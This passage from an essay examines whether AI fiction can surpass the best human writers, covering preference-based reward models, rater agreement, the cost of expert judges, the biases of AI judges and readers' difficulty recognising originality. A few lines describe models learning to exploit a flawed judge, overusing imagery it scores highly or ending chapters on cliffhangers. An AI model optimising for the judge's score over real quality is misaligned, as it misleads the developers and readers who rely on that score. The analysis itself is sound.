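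Averaging can often correct errors in argument. There are many ways to get a date or an inference wrong and usually only one way to get it right, so the right answer tends to be the most common. Averaging helps less with style, because the most common way to finish a comparison is a cliché, and the best way may be one that no earlier writer has used. A hundred fine novelists would describe the same face in a hundred ways, so averaging wouldn't select any of their descriptions. It should therefore take models further past people in reasoning than in style, and make their prose clean, correct and rather bland, which is much how experts describe AI writing before fine-tuning.

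### Proofs, raters and reward

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its examples because it rewards a good result even if no one has produced one like it. In mathematics, a program can check a proof that no person could have found. The reward stays accurate however strong the model becomes, which is one reason models could progress from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis.

Nobody has a program that can check a novel, so developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each text a score, and the predicted chance that a person will prefer text A to text B is

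*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Elo formula in different units. The language model then learns to produce text that scores highly. Read points out that when a quiz asks people to choose between two passages, it uses the same kind of comparison that chatbots are trained to win.

The result depends on whose choices the developers collect. In the imitation experiment, general readers chose the prompted AI's passages 57 percent of the time, but experts rejected the same passages almost three times out of four. A developer who asked only general readers would have concluded that the AI already wrote better than trained writers, and would have trained it to produce more of the same prose.

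General readers' preferences are also a weak signal. In the prompted round, readers agreed with one another about quality only slightly more often than chance. Their published agreement score was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means that two readers chose the same passage about 54 percent of the time. This would happen if the more popular passage in a typical pair got 64 percent of the votes. Collecting more votes reduces the noise, but it brings the reward closer to average taste, which may not be good taste.

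Developers could pay for better judges. The experts received $75 for comparing ten pairs, so 100,000 expert comparisons would cost $750,000, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. If expert judgment is what models' writing has lacked, a company that bought these comparisons could improve it within one or two releases. But some companies may see little reason to do so. Read suspects that most customers want smooth paragraphs for cover letters and book reports, and will not pay for thorny prose.

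Using models as judges is cheaper still, but so far they are poor critics of fiction. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers and an AI judge rated fifteen long machine-written stories out of 100. The AI's ratings were 5.7 points higher on average. Their correlation with the human ratings was 0.55 overall but only 0.38 for style and creativity, where a good judge is most needed. The critic who found the Unslop stories unremarkable noted that ChatGPT rated them very highly. Models have also picked up readers' prejudice in favour of work labelled as human, the subject of *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025). According to Read, this prejudice is even stronger in AI judges than in people.

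Such errors matter more the harder a developer trains a model to score well with the judge. If the judge gives high scores to images like a bronze medal on a blood-coloured ribbon, the next model's stories will use many of them.

### Would readers recognise better writing?

People can recognise better writing than they can produce. Very few could write *Middlemarch*, but many can tell that it is better than most novels. As long as raters can recognise an improvement, training a model on their choices can lead to writing better than any of them could produce, and in principle better than any author has produced. The limits of imitation therefore give little reason to expect progress to stop exactly at the level of the best novelist. It could stop below that level if the raters are careless, or well above it if they are perceptive.

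Some kinds of excellence are easy to notice. A much better comic writer, for example, would make more people laugh. Developers could also reward a model when readers finish a book or recommend it months later, which doesn't require readers to explain why it is good. But people finish bad books too, and a model trained to keep them reading might learn to end every chapter on a cliffhanger.

Readers find depth and originality harder to judge. A commenter on Read's article recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the authors' names. The students tended to prefer the mediocre ones and to dismiss the difficult ones as incoherent. The Unslop contest may have produced a modern example. In comments that the user networked reposted in *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, Gwern wrote that many of the stories could be read as allegories of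 AI systems' own lack of power, and that most judges had not noticed. Gwern may have been reading too much into the stories, but if judges can miss an allegory in a short story, they could miss subtler things in a novel.

Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, asked 115 readers to judge machine-written stories immediately and again after reflection. Both the ratings and how far the readers agreed changed substantially. Raters who compare hundreds of passages a week mostly give first impressions, so they don't rate a text higher for improving on a second reading.

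These limits affect how suddenly models could pull ahead in writing. If most readers can barely tell good prose from great, even a very large improvement would look small in their votes, and a model could pass the best living novelists without any public test recording it. Such an improvement would also be harder to achieve, because developers' raters would seldom reward it in training. *Moby-Dick* came out in 1851, sold poorly in Melville's lifetime and took about seventy years to become widely known as a masterpiece. If a model wrote an equally strange and original book, its developer's raters would quite likely prefer a competent thriller, and training on their ratings would make the next model less likely to write anything so original.
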